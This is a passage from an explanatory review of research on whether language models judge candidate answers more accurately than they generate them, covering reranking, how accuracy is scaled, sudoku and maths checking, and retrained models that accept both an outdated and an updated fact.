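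On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated answers at least as well as people but was less accurate at choosing the correct one. Both models showed this pattern on 7 of the datasets. They had particular trouble with longer texts. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of a news article, it was always correct if the alternatives were on unrelated topics but was correct only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong, while people were accurate in both cases.

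West and colleagues also asked models about text the models had written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. This failure of reading comprehension affects a judge that has to check long answers, but the test doesn't directly compare how accurately models generate and judge.

### Why the results differ

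The four main studies do not measure the same thing:

| Study | Answers the judge sees | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The model's own samples | Average accuracy of those samples |
| Jiang and colleagues | The model's own samples, side by side | One random sample |
| Davidson and colleagues | Correct and wrong answers from the experimenters | Accuracy in generating the answer |
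| West and colleagues | A reference answer among wrong alternatives | Human performance |

A model can be better at judging answers than at generating them without any difference in knowledge, because of where the wrong answers come from. Suppose a model has learned only that a basketball game ended with one of ten scores, which it considers equally likely. When it generates an answer, it picks one of the ten and is right 10% of the time. When it judges answers, it can accept those ten scores and reject all others, so it accepts the correct score and rejects nearly every wrong one that an experimenter invents. Reranking the model's own answers wouldn't improve its accuracy, because they are all among the ten scores it considers equally likely.

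To test the effect of easier alternatives, Jiang and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answers on TriviaQA with correct answers to other questions, and multiplied or divided its wrong answers on maths problems by 100. Choosing became more accurate on both tests, and on TriviaQA it was much more accurate than generating. A judge that can reject supplied errors therefore may not be able to reject the model's own errors, which are usually more plausible.

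This may also help explain a conflict over factual questions. Song and colleagues found gains of less than one point on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, for Qwen-2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They concluded that judging adds little when a question depends only on having learned a fact. Davidson and colleagues reply that the gap exists only when a model has had intermediate exposure to a fact, and disappears once the model has learned it well. But the 72B model answered only 41% of the questions correctly, so most of the facts were not well learned. Their explanation accounts for the whole result only if nearly all the remaining facts were too unfamiliar even to recognise. The studies may also disagree because one used the models' own guesses as candidates and the other used supplied answers.

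The gap between generating and judging also depends on how accuracy is scaled. GPT 5.4 generated the right score for half of the 2013 basketball games and correctly judged 84% of proposed scores, half of which were wrong. But guessing would get 50% on the judging test and almost nothing on the generating test. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, judging is at 0.68 and generating at about 0.50, so the gap shrinks from 34 points to about 18.

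The judge's usefulness also depends on how many proposals are wrong. If nine in ten were wrong, GPT 5.4's verdicts would be right 87% of the time, compared with 90% if it rejected everything.

Tasks differ in how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one, but the model also has to be able to do the check. Song and colleagues tested models on 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution only requires comparing a few rows, columns and blocks. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles with one sample, and selecting answers by its own verdicts added 17.0 points. The 7B model started at 2.1% and gained nothing. Smaller models did gain on maths word problems, where checking has less of an advantage in theory. The researchers suggest that training includes many examples of checking maths but few of checking sudoku.

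The apparent conflict between Song et al. and Jiang et al. arises largely because they tested different models. Both found that LLaMA-2-7B gained nothing from judging its own maths answers and that stronger models did better. Nearly all of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Gains were much larger in later tests described above, such as those with Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, in which models checked answers repeatedly or compared them over many rounds.

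Training objectives may also affect how much a model gains from judging. Jiang and colleagues tested two models from Google's Flan family that had learned partly by filling in missing passages of text. On trivia and truthfulness, these models gained 4.2 to 6.0 points from judging, more than any of the 14 main models. But their training data also differed, so the objective may not be the cause.

### When the judge accepts both answers

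Reranking works only if the judge scores the correct answer above the wrong one. The models that Davidson and colleagues retrained on updated facts did not meet this condition, since they generated the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

This reverses the advantage of judging. A judge that always accepts both answers is right about the new one and wrong about the old one, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, while the generator is right nearly every time.

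Suppose the candidate pool contains both answers, as on a multiple-choice test, and the judge scores each 0.95. Best-of-N reranking then cannot choose between them. Sampling more verdicts would not break the tie, because the model's error in accepting the old answer is systematic. Multiplying the judge's score by the generator's would select the new answer, but only because the generator scores it higher. Someone who asks the model directly whether the old answer is correct will still get a yes, since methods for selecting among answers don't apply to that question.

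Two accepted answers are also hard to reconcile with a single hidden belief. If only one can be correct, consistent beliefs can't give each a 95% chance.

Current commercial models show a milder version of the problem. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a certain place on the Billboard Hot 100, the US singles chart, in a particular week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The effect faded as the gap approached five weeks. It may come partly from confusing nearby dates, since the wrong song is the correct answer for a nearby week.

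The cause is clearer in the controlled experiments. The new training sentences included the new answer but not the fact that the old one had become wrong, and choosing among the model's answers cannot supply that information.
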